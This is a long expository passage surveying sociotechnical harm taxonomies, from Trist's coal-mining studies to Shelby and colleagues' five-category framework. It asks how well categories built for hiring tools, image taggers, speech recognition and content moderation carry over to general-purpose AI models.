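# Sociotechnical harm frameworks and general-purpose AI models

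## What a sociotechnical harm is, and what makes a model general-purpose

A sociotechnical harm is an adverse effect on people or society that arises from a technical system and its social setting together. For example, a job applicant may miss out on an interview because a ranking program gives them a low score and the recruiter has no time to read past the first twenty names. Researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) and responsible computing have developed harm taxonomies, which are organized lists of such harms with definitions. Developers use them to look for potential harms before a release, and investigators use them to record harms afterwards. Most of these taxonomies were based on systems built for one task, such as scoring credit or tagging images. Many AI models now in wide use perform a variety of tasks, so the same model may draft contracts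 for one customer and tell bedtime stories for another.

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) describes harms as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's operation in the world. It attributes them to the interaction between technical components and power relations in society. On this account, a harm has to be experienced by someone, so an insulting caption that a program generates but nobody ever sees is a reason to worry but not yet a harm.

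### From the coal face to the computer

The word "sociotechnical" comes from research on British coal mining. In 1949, output in the newly nationalised industry lagged behind mechanisation, and absenteeism averaged 20%. The Tavistock Institute, a research body in London, was looking for working practices that might raise productivity cheaply. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled that Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported on a seam called the Haighmoor. The men there worked in small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. Accidents and absences were few, and output was high. Elsewhere in the pit, the "longwall" method, which cut coal along one very long face, had reduced each man to one task under coercive supervision. *Sociotechnical Systems*, Talking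 About Organizations' discussion of the paper that Trist and Bamforth published in 1951, explains that the longwall had broken up older teams who dug side by side and did every task themselves. Longwall men worked far apart and in separate shifts. The Haighmoor miners had recovered the old cohesion with more machinery, so mechanisation had not made the longwall's working conditions inevitable. Trist concluded that economic performance and job satisfaction both depend on the "goodness of fit" between people and equipment.

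Chen and Metcalf recount in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* that management theorists and human-computer interaction researchers took up the idea, followed a little later by scholars of science and technology. In *The Intellectual Challenge of CSCW*, a paper on software for groups at work, Ackerman (2000) named the "social–technical gap" between what designers know people need socially and what they can support technically. For example, a professor may hide a home telephone number from all students and then give it to one for a consultation. People make such exceptions without effort, but privacy software requires them to sort everyone into categories beforehand. Software can therefore be "technically working" without being "organizationally workable". Chen and Metcalf complain that "sociotechnical" is now used loosely in AI policy, where some writers leave it undefined and others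 apply it to anything too messy for engineers. In the stricter sense, calling a technology sociotechnical implies that nobody can explain how it turns out by studying only the machine or only the people.

### Why a fault is neither necessary nor sufficient

Suppose a firm buys a program that ranks job applications. In tests it predicts well which candidates experienced interviewers would favour, and it errs equally often for men and for women. At head office, a recruiter reads every file and treats the ranking as advice. At a branch office, one overworked manager rejects everyone below a cut-off. The program is identical in both places and its error rate may be too, but at the branch each mistaken low score ends an application. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) makes the related point that when an automated résumé screen wrongly rejects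 a candidate, it can shut them out entirely, while a wrong pass gives the employer a little extra work. The branch manager could do damage even with a flawless ranking, for example by using it to decide whom to dismiss, a purpose for which nobody tested it. Conversely, if a bug made the program score every applicant from one town at zero, the head-office recruiter would notice when reading the files and ignore the scores, so the bug would harm no applicant there.

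Real hiring tools show a somewhat similar pattern. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined decisions by algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics, which recommends applicants based on how they play online games. The study analyzed 1,746 positions separately, because US guidelines assess discrimination job by job, and found evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the algorithms passed some groups at markedly lower rates than others. Fortune (2026) reported that the vendor's own earlier analysis had found no disparities large enough for legal scrutiny, and that the new study did not dispute the vendor's calculations. Both findings can be true because a tool can pass groups at similar rates on average and still pass one group at a much lower rate for a particular job. Adverse impact is a warning sign, but it does not settle whether a tool is unlawfully discriminatory. Under American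 law, as Selbst and colleagues explain, it also matters whether the test was related to the job and whether the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative.

*New Research on AI and Fairness in Hiring* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2025) describes a three-year field study of a global consumer goods company that replaced résumé reviews with AI assessments to reduce bias. According to Business Report's *How AI hiring systems may be oversimplifying ‘fairness’*, decisions became more standardised, but the pool of candidates gradually narrowed and managers had less room to weigh local circumstances. These problems came with the consistency the company wanted and did not require a malfunction. However, the study covers only one company, and a narrower pool does not show that any particular person was harmed.

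### Harm, hazard, risk and failure mode

Writers on AI often use four terms interchangeably, and the branch office example also shows how they differ. A harm is the damage that someone suffers, here the qualified applicant's lost interview. A hazard is a source of possible damage, such as a cut-off that nobody checks, and it exists even on days when no qualified applicant falls below it. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A failure mode is the way a system, its makers or its users went wrong. Here, the manager treated advice as a final decision, or perhaps a developer trained the program on unbalanced data.

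An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute shows why harms and hazards need to be kept separate. It defines harms as realised negative impacts and hazards, more loosely than above, as the possibility or probability of future harm. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities treated the broken levee as the hazard and built a flood control system for $14.5 billion. But nearly 1,400 people had died through a combination of the storm, the levee, depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure, so a better levee removes only one of the hazards. The essay describes the same problem in AI governance, where each company reduces the hazards in its own component and nobody checks whether the people affected suffer less.

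A framework can sort its entries by effect, by cause or by the person affected. The lost interview goes under "lost opportunities" in a list of effects and under "unchecked automation" in a list of causes. In a list of affected people, it goes under third parties, who are affected by a system they did not choose to use. Shelby and colleagues found all three ways of sorting in earlier work, along with lists confined to one domain, such as social media, or to one type of model. One list of causes contains four problematic behaviours of algorithms: discrimination, distortion, exploitation and misjudgement. Shelby and colleagues consider such lists useful to an engineer examining a particular technology, but often of limited help in foreseeing who or what will be harmed.

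Whether a taxonomy lists causes, effects or affected people matters for new technology. A list of causes may need new entries whenever the technology changes. A list of effects can last longer, because losing a job is the same harm whatever produced the decision, but it gives an engineer little idea of where to look for the cause. A list of affected people is limited by its author's knowledge of who will encounter the system. Two researchers can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether a taxonomy covers it, because one is thinking of the effect and the other of the mechanism.

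### The abstraction traps

Computer scientists usually describe a system only by its inputs and outputs, a practice called abstraction. Selbst and colleagues argued that abstraction misleads people who try to make algorithms fair, because fairness is a property of courts and workplaces rather than of the tools used in them. They described five ways this happens, which they called traps. Their running example is a program that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court.

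- **Framing:** the designer models too little of the system. A guarantee that the scores treat racial groups alike may be worthless if judges follow the scores only some of the time, or depart from them in biased ways.
- **Formalism:** the designer takes a mathematical definition for the whole meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure and context and stays open to political dispute.
- **Ripple effect:** the designer overlooks how a new tool changes the people around it. Judges may come to defer to scores, or to care more about the one aim of punishment that the scores measure.
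- **Solutionism:** the designer never asks whether the problem needs technology at all.
- **Portability:** the designer carries a solution from one social setting to another where its assumptions fail.

The portability trap bears most directly on general-purpose models. Programmers learn to prize code that works anywhere, and machine learning encourages this because it classifies problems by their mathematical form. Predicting whether someone will reoffend, default on a loan or turn out to be a bad employee is in each case a choice between two labels, so the same software can be used for all three. But the worst error may be a wrongful rejection in hiring and a wrongful detention before a trial, so a definition of fairness that equalises one kind of error can suit an employer but not a court. A designer who avoids the framing trap by building in the facts of a particular court ends up with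 a system that works poorly elsewhere. Selbst and colleagues add that even two court districts may differ too much for a system to be transferred between them. They also think existing statistical methods for moving a model between settings describe the change of setting far too thinly, because these methods represent it only as a shift in the data.

They borrow an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for West Africa. The equipment failed there, partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity. There is some evidence from software too. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) cites research in which practitioners found off-the-shelf fairness toolkits hard to adapt to their own uses, though this doesn't show that unadapted tools do harm.

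The portability trap, as Selbst and colleagues define it, concerns a solution made for one setting and moved to another. It is not obvious that the trap applies to a general-purpose model, which is designed and sold to be portable and was made for no particular setting. Somebody may still adapt the model to a given office later, by instructing or retraining it. The danger is that everyone involved assumes somebody else has done this work. The trap can also apply to a harm taxonomy, since a list drawn up for image taggers is also a tool made for one setting.

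### Task-specific systems and general-purpose models

Developers build and test a task-specific system for a single defined task. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Developers collect past cases with the right answers, such as old job applications and their outcomes, and train a program to reproduce the answers. They then test the program on cases they held back. The task determines what counts as an error and roughly what inputs an evaluator should expect.

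A general-purpose model, or foundation model, is one that developers train without one specific task in mind and that others can adapt to many tasks. Wang and colleagues, who shorten "general-purpose AI" to GPAI, quote the definition in the European Union's AI Act. The Act defines such a model as one that shows significant generality, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks regardless of how its maker puts it on the market, and can be built into many different products. The definition includes models that learn from large amounts of data by self-supervision.

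In self-supervised training, the answers come from the training data themselves. Some language models learn by predicting a word that has been hidden from a sentence. The hidden word is the answer, so nobody has to label anything. Other models learn by predicting the next word from the words before it. Over an enormous amount of text, the model builds an internal representation of how words relate to one another. Wang and colleagues leave open the disputed question of whether this amounts to grasping meaning, but the representation is what allows the model to summarise a lease or sort job applications although nobody trained it specifically to do either.

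A customer can then fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on examples of one job, without knowing how the original developer built it and without the developer knowing what the customer wants it for. Wang and colleagues still count the result as general-purpose AI and argue that regulators should focus on uses rather than models. The boundary is not exact. Some developers use self-supervision to build systems for one specific job, and BERT, an older language model, learned by self-supervision but does not produce fluent new text.

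A model is the trained component, and a system is the product built around it, including its instructions, filters, user interface and connections to other software. Suppose a model has learned from its training text to associate nursing with women, and is used both in a program that ranks job applications and in an app that writes children's stories. In the program, that association can keep a man from getting an interview. In the app, it gives a child one more story in which the nurse is a woman. The hazard is in the model and is the same in both systems, but the harms differ in kind and affect different people. Testing often misses this difference. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) observes that many evaluations look purely or mainly at the technical side of AI, even though AI in use always has a social side.

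A taxonomy of harms from hiring tools or image taggers could start from a known task and, usually, a fair idea of whom the system would affect. The developer of a general-purpose model either has no known task or affected group to start from, or has too many to list completely. Do categories of harm drawn from single-task systems also work for general-purpose models?

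## Earlier frameworks, each built around one kind of system

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers coined many of the terms in today's harm taxonomies while studying programs that scored loan applicants, tagged photographs, transcribed speech or sorted social media posts. They could usually say what a program was for, whom it affected, what it had decided or produced, and which organisation ran it.

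### Allocative and representational harm

In a 2017 conference paper, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished two kinds of harm. An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly deprives a social group of opportunities or resources. A representational harm occurs when a system's outputs damage a group's standing in society, for example by repeating a stereotype. Crawford presented the distinction to machine learning researchers in a keynote talk that year. As Gizmodo (2017) reported, Crawford's examples included a hypothetical bank whose program keeps refusing mortgages to women, and real software that wrongly detects blinking when East Asian people smile. Crawford pointed out that machine learning researchers use "bias" in a narrow sense, for example to mean an error in estimation or an unrepresentative sample, and that they had paid less attention to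 how their systems affected different populations.

Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that much of the early work on fairness dealt with allocative harm. Allocative harm is easier to count than representational harm. If a bank receives 100 mortgage applications from men and 100 from women, and approves 60 of the men and 40 of the women, an auditor can see from its records that women succeed two-thirds as often as men. The gap may not be unfair, since the applicants may differ in income, but the auditor knows what to count and whom to ask about it. A bank keeps no comparable record of representational harms such as stereotyping. Crawford described these harms as long-term, diffuse and difficult to formalise.

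A representational harm can lead to an allocative one. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported that searching for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant might see the advertisement and reject them, which would be an allocative harm. Crawford argued that associating Black people with crime does damage even when no job is at stake. She also doubted the usual remedy of deleting the offending words or data, because somebody has to decide what counts as neutral.

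In 2017, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, also published a chart of harms from automated decisions. The chart, in *Unfairness By Algorithm*, draws on a review of books, articles and advocacy pieces on algorithmic discrimination. It sorts the harms into loss of opportunity, economic loss, social detriment and loss of liberty, and marks each as individual or collective and as illegal or merely unfair. An updated version, *Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making* (2025), illustrates the legal distinction with two hiring tools. One excludes candidates by birth year, which FPF classes as illegal because civil rights laws protect age. The other filters candidates by how close they live to the workplace and so excludes people of colour, which FPF classes as unfair but typically legal.

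To use the chart, an auditor has to know what the decision was about, because employment, insurance and housing have different laws. The auditor also needs an employer, insurer or landlord to hold responsible. FPF's *Potential Harms And Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision-making and Generative AI* (2025) kept the four groups, except that it changed the last to "loss of liberty or life". It put the heightened risks of generative AI in a separate table.

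### Image tagging

An image tagger attaches words to a photograph to describe what matters in it. Blind people use these tags to learn what a picture shows, and photo software uses them for search. Katzman and colleagues distinguish tagging from object recognition, which tries to identify everything in view, often so that a machine such as a car can react. Tags are often meant for people to read, so the choice of tags reflects a view about who and what is important. For example, a tagger might label a photograph of marching suffragists "people", "walking" and "street". These tags are all correct, but they omit that the marchers are women protesting about their treatment as women.

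Katzman and colleagues divided representational harm into four types. An image tagger reifies social groups when it treats their boundaries as natural and fixed, as gender classifiers do when they assign one of two genders based on a person's appearance. It stereotypes women when it tags female doctors as nurses. It demeans a religious group when it tags the group's wedding clothes as a "costume", and it erases Judaism when it has tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah. The researchers treated a fifth problem separately. A tagger that sorts people into groups without asking them denies them the ability to identify themselves, which harms those particular people.

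The four main types, by contrast, are harms to the standing of a whole group, and Katzman and colleagues hold that they affect all its members, which would include those who never see the photograph. This is hard to reconcile with Shelby and colleagues' definition of harm as an adverse lived experience, although they based their own list of representational harms on Katzman and colleagues' list.

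The paper also compares five ways of measuring unfairness in taggers. Researchers can search for tags they already know to be offensive, compare how often different groups receive a tag, or compare accuracy between groups. They can also alter a picture to see whether the tags change, or examine the model's internal representations. Katzman and colleagues showed with examples that each method could detect each of the four harms. A stereotype about doctors might appear as a difference in accuracy, if the tagger applies "doctor" more reliably to men, or in frequency, if it gives men tags about professions and women tags about appearance. Researchers therefore need to state which harm they mean to measure, because readers can't infer it from the score. Most of these examples are hypothetical, and the paper doesn't estimate how common any of the harms are.

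Removing one harm can make another worse. If a developer deletes all gender tags from an image tagger, it stops imposing genders on people, but it also stops mentioning women where their presence matters. Katzman and colleagues think the intended use can partly settle such conflicts. A social media company might delete the tags to avoid insulting anyone, while a company that describes pictures to blind people might keep them because it considers leaving groups out worse than an occasional mistake.

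Katzman and colleagues could assume a list of available tags and, usually, a known purpose for them. Even so, they thought it impossible to foresee every harmful combination of tag and image. When Google Photos tagged a picture of Black people "gorillas", neither the word nor the picture would have been objectionable alone, so a tester would have had to think of the two together.

### Speech recognition and quality of service

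Some systems work worse for some people, without handing out resources or describing anybody. Shelby and colleagues credit the term "quality-of-service harm" to Microsoft's *Fairlearn* (2020), a paper on a free toolkit for checking the fairness of AI systems. Wallach, who had helped draw the 2017 distinction, was one of its authors. Their example is a face recognition system that does not consistently recognise people with particular skin tones. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide to the toolkit, explains that such harm can occur even if the system withholds no opportunity, resource or information.

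Users of the toolkit choose a characteristic, such as sex, and a performance measure, such as accuracy, and see the results for each group side by side. This requires data that record both the right answers and each person's group. Such data rarely exist for stereotyping or insults, and Microsoft acknowledged that the toolkit could not directly reduce these harms.

Microsoft's *Fairness-related harms in AI systems* gives speech recognition as another example. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched 2,141 short clips from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip. Human experts had already transcribed the interviews, and the researchers treated these transcripts as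 correct. They then calculated each system's word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words in the human transcript

A system that gets one word wrong, drops another and adds a third in a ten-word sentence has an error rate of 0.3. The average rate across the five systems was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. For Black men, it was 0.41. Microsoft's system did best overall, with 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers, and Apple's did worst, with 0.45 and 0.23. If transcripts with an error rate above 0.5 are counted as unusable, 23% of the Black speakers' clips had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

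Missing words could not explain the gap, because the systems' vocabularies contained at least 98% of the words that either group used. The companies' language models, which predict likely next words, were not available, so the researchers tested three public ones. These predicted the Black speakers' words better on average. The remaining candidate was the acoustic models, which interpret the sounds. Consistent with this, the gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases.

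All the white speakers in the study came from California and all the Black speakers from North Carolina, Washington or Rochester, New York, so the effects of region and race are hard to separate. In Rochester, where the Black speakers used fewer features of African American Vernacular English, error rates were close to those in California, which suggests that dialect accounts for part of the gap. The figures describe products from 2020 or earlier and may not hold for current ones.

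*I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) found that speech recognition errors made the African American users it studied feel like outsiders, an effect that error rates don't measure. One participant, whom Shelby and colleagues quote, described speaking differently to get a clear response.

Koenecke and colleagues could measure the disparity because transcription is a single task with an agreed right answer and the interview collections recorded each speaker's race. The person talking to the system was also the one it served badly.

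### Posts on social platforms

None of these frameworks ranks harms by how bad they are, and FPF expressly declined to. Social media companies have to rank them, because their moderators must decide which posts to deal with first. Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 52 people over ten months for *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, to find out what makes one harm worse than another. Forty were experts, mostly in content moderation and policy, and twelve were ordinary social media users. Each sorted 20 cards from most to least severe while thinking aloud. The cards carried labels such as "hate speech", "animal abuse" and "regulated goods", which the researchers had condensed from 66 kinds of rule violation on eleven platforms.

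From the participants' reasoning, Scheuerman and colleagues derived four types of harm: physical, emotional, relational and financial. They also named eight dimensions that affect severity:

- whether one takes the perspective of the person acting, the target or a viewer
- the actor's apparent intent
- how much choice the harmed person had
- the personal experience of whoever is judging
- the number of people attacking or affected
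- the urgency of a response
- the vulnerability of the target or viewer
- whether the harm happens in public or in private

The paper discusses a ninth, the medium, in the same way but does not list it. Twenty-seven participants thought images were worse than text.

Nearly everyone ranked direct harm to children at the top. They disagreed more about drugs. An engineer ranked sales of hard drugs low, reasoning that buyers know what they are buying, while a woman who belonged to several groups for mothers of addicts ranked them high. Participants, even the legal experts, did not think illegality in itself made content worse. They also did not treat common harms as more severe than rare ones, since spam is everywhere and mostly just annoying.

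The participants could only rank what was on the cards, and the cards came from the platforms' own rules, so a harm that no platform prohibited was unlikely to come up. The framework also assumes that somebody posted something, somebody else was its target or saw it, and a company could remove it. Intent is easier to discuss when a person wrote the post than when a program generated the text on request.

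### Whether the product works at all

As first defined, allocative and quality-of-service harms both concern groups that a system treats worse than others, so a system that fails everyone may not count as causing either. For example, New York's transit authority ran a face recognition trial with a reported error rate of 100%. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) cite this trial in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* among many examples of AI products that did not work. They argue that critics, regulators and fairness researchers too often assume that a system works and move directly to ethical questions about it.

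Audits of hiring tools, for example, commonly check the "four-fifths rule", under which the tool should pass applicants from each protected group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. According to Raji and colleagues, these audits rarely check whether the tool can predict what it is supposed to predict. A tool that chose applicants at random would probably pass such an audit if there were enough applicants.

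Raji and colleagues started from a public repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, which journalists had helped to compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of technology described as AI, machine learning or data-driven caused the reported harm. They labelled each case by what had gone wrong, then revised and merged the labels into four groups.

The first group contains impossible tasks, such as detecting criminality from a face, which no system could do. Raji and colleagues put predictive policing here too, because nobody has accurate records of where and when all crimes occur. Engineering failures come from bad design, careless building or a missing safeguard. Idaho, for example, used a formula to limit disability assistance after discarding two-thirds of its records because they contained errors or nonsensical data. Post-deployment failures occur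 when a product is used in conditions or by people its makers did not plan for. In Las Vegas, police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face recognition searches. Communication failures occur when sellers or developers misstate what a product can do. Amazon's publicity for its face recognition service used confidence thresholds of 80% or 85%. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran the service on its default setting, the service wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon then said police should use 95% or 99%.

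A list of failures separates cases that look alike in a list of effects. A person who loses disability assistance in Idaho and a person wrongly singled out by a predictive policing tool have both been harmed by a public authority's software. In Idaho, better data and a working appeals process might have helped. If Raji and colleagues are right about predictive policing, better engineering would not fix it, and the police should not buy it. The failure list also suggests different legal remedies. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim about a product without proving discrimination or an intent to deceive.

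Raji and colleagues selected only cases in which the technology failed, so their 283 cases can't show how often AI products fail, and they leave out harms from products that work as intended. The names in the failure list also don't indicate who gets hurt. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) combines the two approaches. It looks for causes at each stage of building and using a system, and borrows the 2017 distinction to describe the consequences.

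Raji and colleagues needed a purpose against which to judge failure, but not a known affected group or a single operator, since their cases involve vendors, developers and customers who misunderstood one another. They admit that "functionality" is hard to define, because a product may meet its seller's specification without solving the customer's problem. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) nevertheless reprinted their taxonomy for general-purpose AI, where people may be confused about what a model can do.

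Most of these authors did not list their assumptions, so the last column of the table infers them from the systems they studied.

| Framework | System behind it | Categories | What its makers could take for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach | Decision systems for allocative harm; search, advertising and image software for representational harm | Allocative, representational | For allocative harm, a recorded decision, known applicants and one responsible lender or employer; for representational harm, much less |
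| FPF | Automated decisions | Loss of opportunity, economic loss, social detriment, loss of liberty (later "liberty or life") | A known subject of decision, a body of law and a responsible organisation |
| Katzman and colleagues | Image taggers | Reifying, stereotyping, demeaning, erasing; also denying self-identification | A list of available tags and, usually, a known use |
| Microsoft | Prediction systems, including face recognition | Quality of service, alongside allocation and several representational harms | One task, right answers to compare with, and data on each person's group |
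| Scheuerman and colleagues | Social media platforms | Physical, emotional, relational, financial, each more or less severe | A post, a person who posted it, a target or viewer, and a platform that can remove it |
| Raji and colleagues | AI products that failed in use | Impossible tasks, engineering, post-deployment and communication failures | A purpose against which to judge failure |

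## The five categories of Shelby and colleagues

The frameworks in the table above use different vocabularies, which a developer would have to reconcile before checking a product against all of them. Shelby and colleagues, a team of eleven researchers, nine of whom listed Google as an affiliation, tried to do this by collecting descriptions of algorithmic harm from across computing research and sorting them into a single taxonomy. They circulated it in 2022 and published it in 2023. It has five categories, divided into 20 sub-types and about 60 more specific harms. The team meant it to apply to many kinds of system, including ones that generate text or images.

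### How the team made the list

The team carried out a scoping review, which maps what a body of literature contains without trying to settle which findings are right. In February 2022 they began searching the ACM Guide to Computing Literature, a database of computing research, for eight phrases. Five were general terms such as "AI harm" and "data harm", two were for allocative and representational harm, and the last was for taxonomies of harm. They found 118 papers, or 85 without duplicates. They added 125 items by following up those papers' references and looking through material from other organisations, including the US standards agency NIST and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI going wrong. Each item had to discuss both an algorithmic technology and some harm or adverse impact from it. The team excluded 38 items that did not meet this requirement or that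 they could not get in full, which left 172.

The choice of search phrases probably affected the result. The team searched for the phrases "allocative harm" and "representational harm", but not for "privacy", "misinformation" or "quality of service". Authors who write "allocative harm" are likely to have taken the term, directly or indirectly, from the same 2017 paper, so searching for it would tend to find people who agree on its meaning. Shelby and colleagues report strong agreement in the literature on the definitions of representational, allocative and quality-of-service harm, but the search may explain some of the agreement on the first two.

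Two researchers independently read every text in full and recorded how it described harm. They gave each new kind of harm a short label, or code, and noted repeats under existing codes, aiming to continue until further reading produced nothing new. The team then merged codes that meant the same thing, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and grouped the rest. If a group of similar harms had several names, they kept the one most common in the literature. They repeated the grouping three times, with the aim of making it clear to someone who works on products and knows very little about harms. They talked through disagreements. Researchers' judgement is part of their method, reflexive thematic analysis, so another team could reasonably have drawn the boundaries elsewhere.

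Finally, they consulted product managers, software engineers, user researchers, and a group of ethicists and social scientists, who suggested references and clearer wording and tried the categories on existing or imagined projects. All four groups build or study technology. The team did not consult a separate group of people whom algorithmic systems had harmed.

Shelby and colleagues stopped collecting texts in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their collection included a taxonomy of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, and they took several examples from it. But few members of the public had used a general-purpose chatbot by then, so researchers had little everyday use to observe. Shelby and colleagues acknowledged that there might be little research on users or society to draw on for new kinds of algorithm, such as code generation and text-to-image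 models.

### An uneven vocabulary

| Category | Sub-types | Codes merged into it |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing and alienating social groups; denying people the opportunity to self-identify; reifying social categories | 14 |
| Allocative | Opportunity loss; economic loss | 11 |
| Quality-of-service | Alienation; increased labour; service or benefit loss | 10 |
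| Interpersonal | Loss of agency or social control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violations | 66 |
| Societal | Information; cultural; political and civic; macro socio-economic; environmental | 68 |

Interpersonal and societal harms account for 134 of the 169 codes, or 79%, but only nine of the 20 sub-types. Those nine average about 15 codes each, compared with about three for the other eleven. The codes are different descriptions of harm, so their numbers don't measure how many people suffer each kind or how many papers discuss it. They suggest that researchers had settled on a few terms for unfair decisions and insulting outputs, but were still describing everything else in their own words.

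The sub-types vary in breadth. "Reifying social categories" is narrow enough that two people could probably agree on whether an image tagger does it. "Political and civic harms" includes wrongful arrest, election interference and a government's loss of legitimacy, which have different victims and need different remedies, so recording only this sub-type gives very little information about what happened.

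Shelby and colleagues associate representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms more closely with developers' choices, such as which data to train on or where to set a threshold. Interpersonal and societal harms depend more on who uses a system and what for, which may be one reason the terms for these harms are less settled. In March 2022, while the team was still collecting texts, the research institute Data & Society held a workshop on neglected algorithmic harms. According to Data & Society's *The Social Life of Algorithmic Harms Workshop*, privacy and unfairness had received most of the attention in AI governance, and they are also the problems for which developers can most easily identify technical solutions. The organisers chose to start from harms that extend beyond the technical system.

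### Harms that depend on group identity

In this taxonomy, a representational harm occurs when a system reinforces the subordination of a social group. Five of the six sub-types match the list by Katzman and colleagues, though the examples come from many more technologies. A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" stereotyped Black women by returning a disproportionate number of pictures of them. The stereotype concerns Black women in particular, so a tester who checked results separately by race and by gender might miss it. In an example of erasure, a person in a lesbian relationship searched for "lesbian wedding" and saw straight weddings.

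The remaining sub-type, alienating social groups, resembles erasure in that the output omits something, but it also depends partly on how somebody feels about the omission. It occurs when a system's output fails to acknowledge that someone belongs to a group, or ignores an injustice the group has suffered, and the person feels cut off as a result. The tagger that labelled the suffragists' march "people", "walking" and "street" would be an example if a woman looking at the photograph felt that the labels left her out.

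Shelby and colleagues define allocative harm more narrowly than the 2017 definition does. The system must withhold opportunities, resources or information from historically marginalised groups in an area that affects material well-being, such as housing or health care. Opportunity loss includes a wrongly refused mortgage or kidney transplant. Economic loss is directly financial. For example, some video platforms use software to decide which videos can carry advertisements. The software may penalise words with several meanings, which has cost queer and trans creators and creators of colour a disproportionate amount of income.

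Another example of economic loss comes from the work on language models. A model might produce text that takes business from artists by exploiting their ideas without breaking copyright law. Artists as such are not a historically marginalised group, so the example doesn't really fit the definition it is supposed to illustrate. But most readers would agree that the artists had lost money, and a practitioner would probably classify the case as economic loss anyway.

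Quality-of-service harm keeps the meaning that Microsoft gave it. Shelby and colleagues illustrated its three sub-types with quotations from the study of speech recognition errors by Mengesha and colleagues. Alienation is the frustration or sense of exclusion that people feel when a product doesn't work for them because of who they are. It differs from the similarly named sub-type of representational harm, which concerns what an output depicts or leaves out. Increased labour is the extra effort that a person makes to be understood, and service or benefit loss is what they miss out on when the product still fails. One participant described a voice message that came out meaning the opposite of what they intended and wasted a third party's time.

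All three categories depend on comparing groups or on what a system does to a group's standing, so a product that fails everyone equally falls outside them. Shelby and colleagues cite Raji and colleagues on products that do not work, but their own taxonomy has no category for such products. Anyone using it has to look for the consequences under interpersonal or societal harm.

### Harms between people and across society

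The category "interpersonal harm" covers damage to relations between people, to relations between a person and an institution, and to a person's sense of self, so its name is slightly misleading. In one example of loss of agency, a photo app showed a user a picture of their dead mother during the working day, which distracted them for the rest of the day. People also lose agency when they have to use a system to obtain something basic such as housing, or when a feed gradually draws them towards disordered eating or white supremacy.

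Technology-facilitated violence involves someone who intends harm. One woman had recently left a controlling partner, who had begun turning up wherever she was. Her car's air conditioning kept turning off while she was driving, and the car company told her that a second person was connected to the car's app. The app worked as designed, so testing it for errors would not have revealed the danger.

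Diminished health and well-being includes bodily injury, so a collision caused by a self-driving car belongs under interpersonal harm even if nobody's relationships are affected. It also includes distress, as when a woman kept seeing advertisements for maternity clothes after a miscarriage. Privacy violations include unwanted inferences as well as leaks. In a well-known case, a shop's analytics correctly inferred that a man's daughter was pregnant before he knew. Wrong inferences can also be harmful, for example if someone acts on a mistaken guess about a person's sexuality.

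The boundaries between these sub-types are loose. Shelby and colleagues illustrate diminished health and well-being with the case of a loan app that sent WhatsApp messages to a borrower's friends and relatives saying that the borrower had not repaid a loan. The borrower lost friends and a job, and attempted suicide. The case would illustrate privacy violations equally well. The lost job was also an economic loss, though they do not say whether the borrower belonged to a marginalised group.

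Societal harms often build up without any single incident that an investigator could point to. Information harms include false information, whether or not anyone means to deceive, and "malinformation", which is true information that someone spreads to cause harm. Cultural harms include the loss of practices and objects that matter to a culture, and the spread of false ideas about a group. The team's example is an image search for "thug" that returned mostly Black men, which a participant in one study thought damaged Black families and the whole Black community. The same result could also be classified as stereotyping, but calling it a cultural harm draws attention to the effect of millions of people seeing it.

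Political and civic harms range from election interference to errors in court transcripts. Macro socio-economic harms include job losses, deskilling (when workers lose skills or employers stop valuing them), poor conditions for people who label data, and "flash crashes", in which automated trading makes markets fall suddenly. Environmental harms include computing's use of energy and water, waste from discarded equipment, and injury to animals. Some of these harms do not fit easily with the team's definition of harm as an adverse lived experience, since a data centre can deplete a water supply long before any resident notices.

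### One job interview, five categories

In an automated video interview, candidates record answers to preset questions with no interviewer present. Software transcribes the answers and may score them. The tool has a single task and the employer knows who the candidates are, so harm taxonomies ought to work best on this kind of system.

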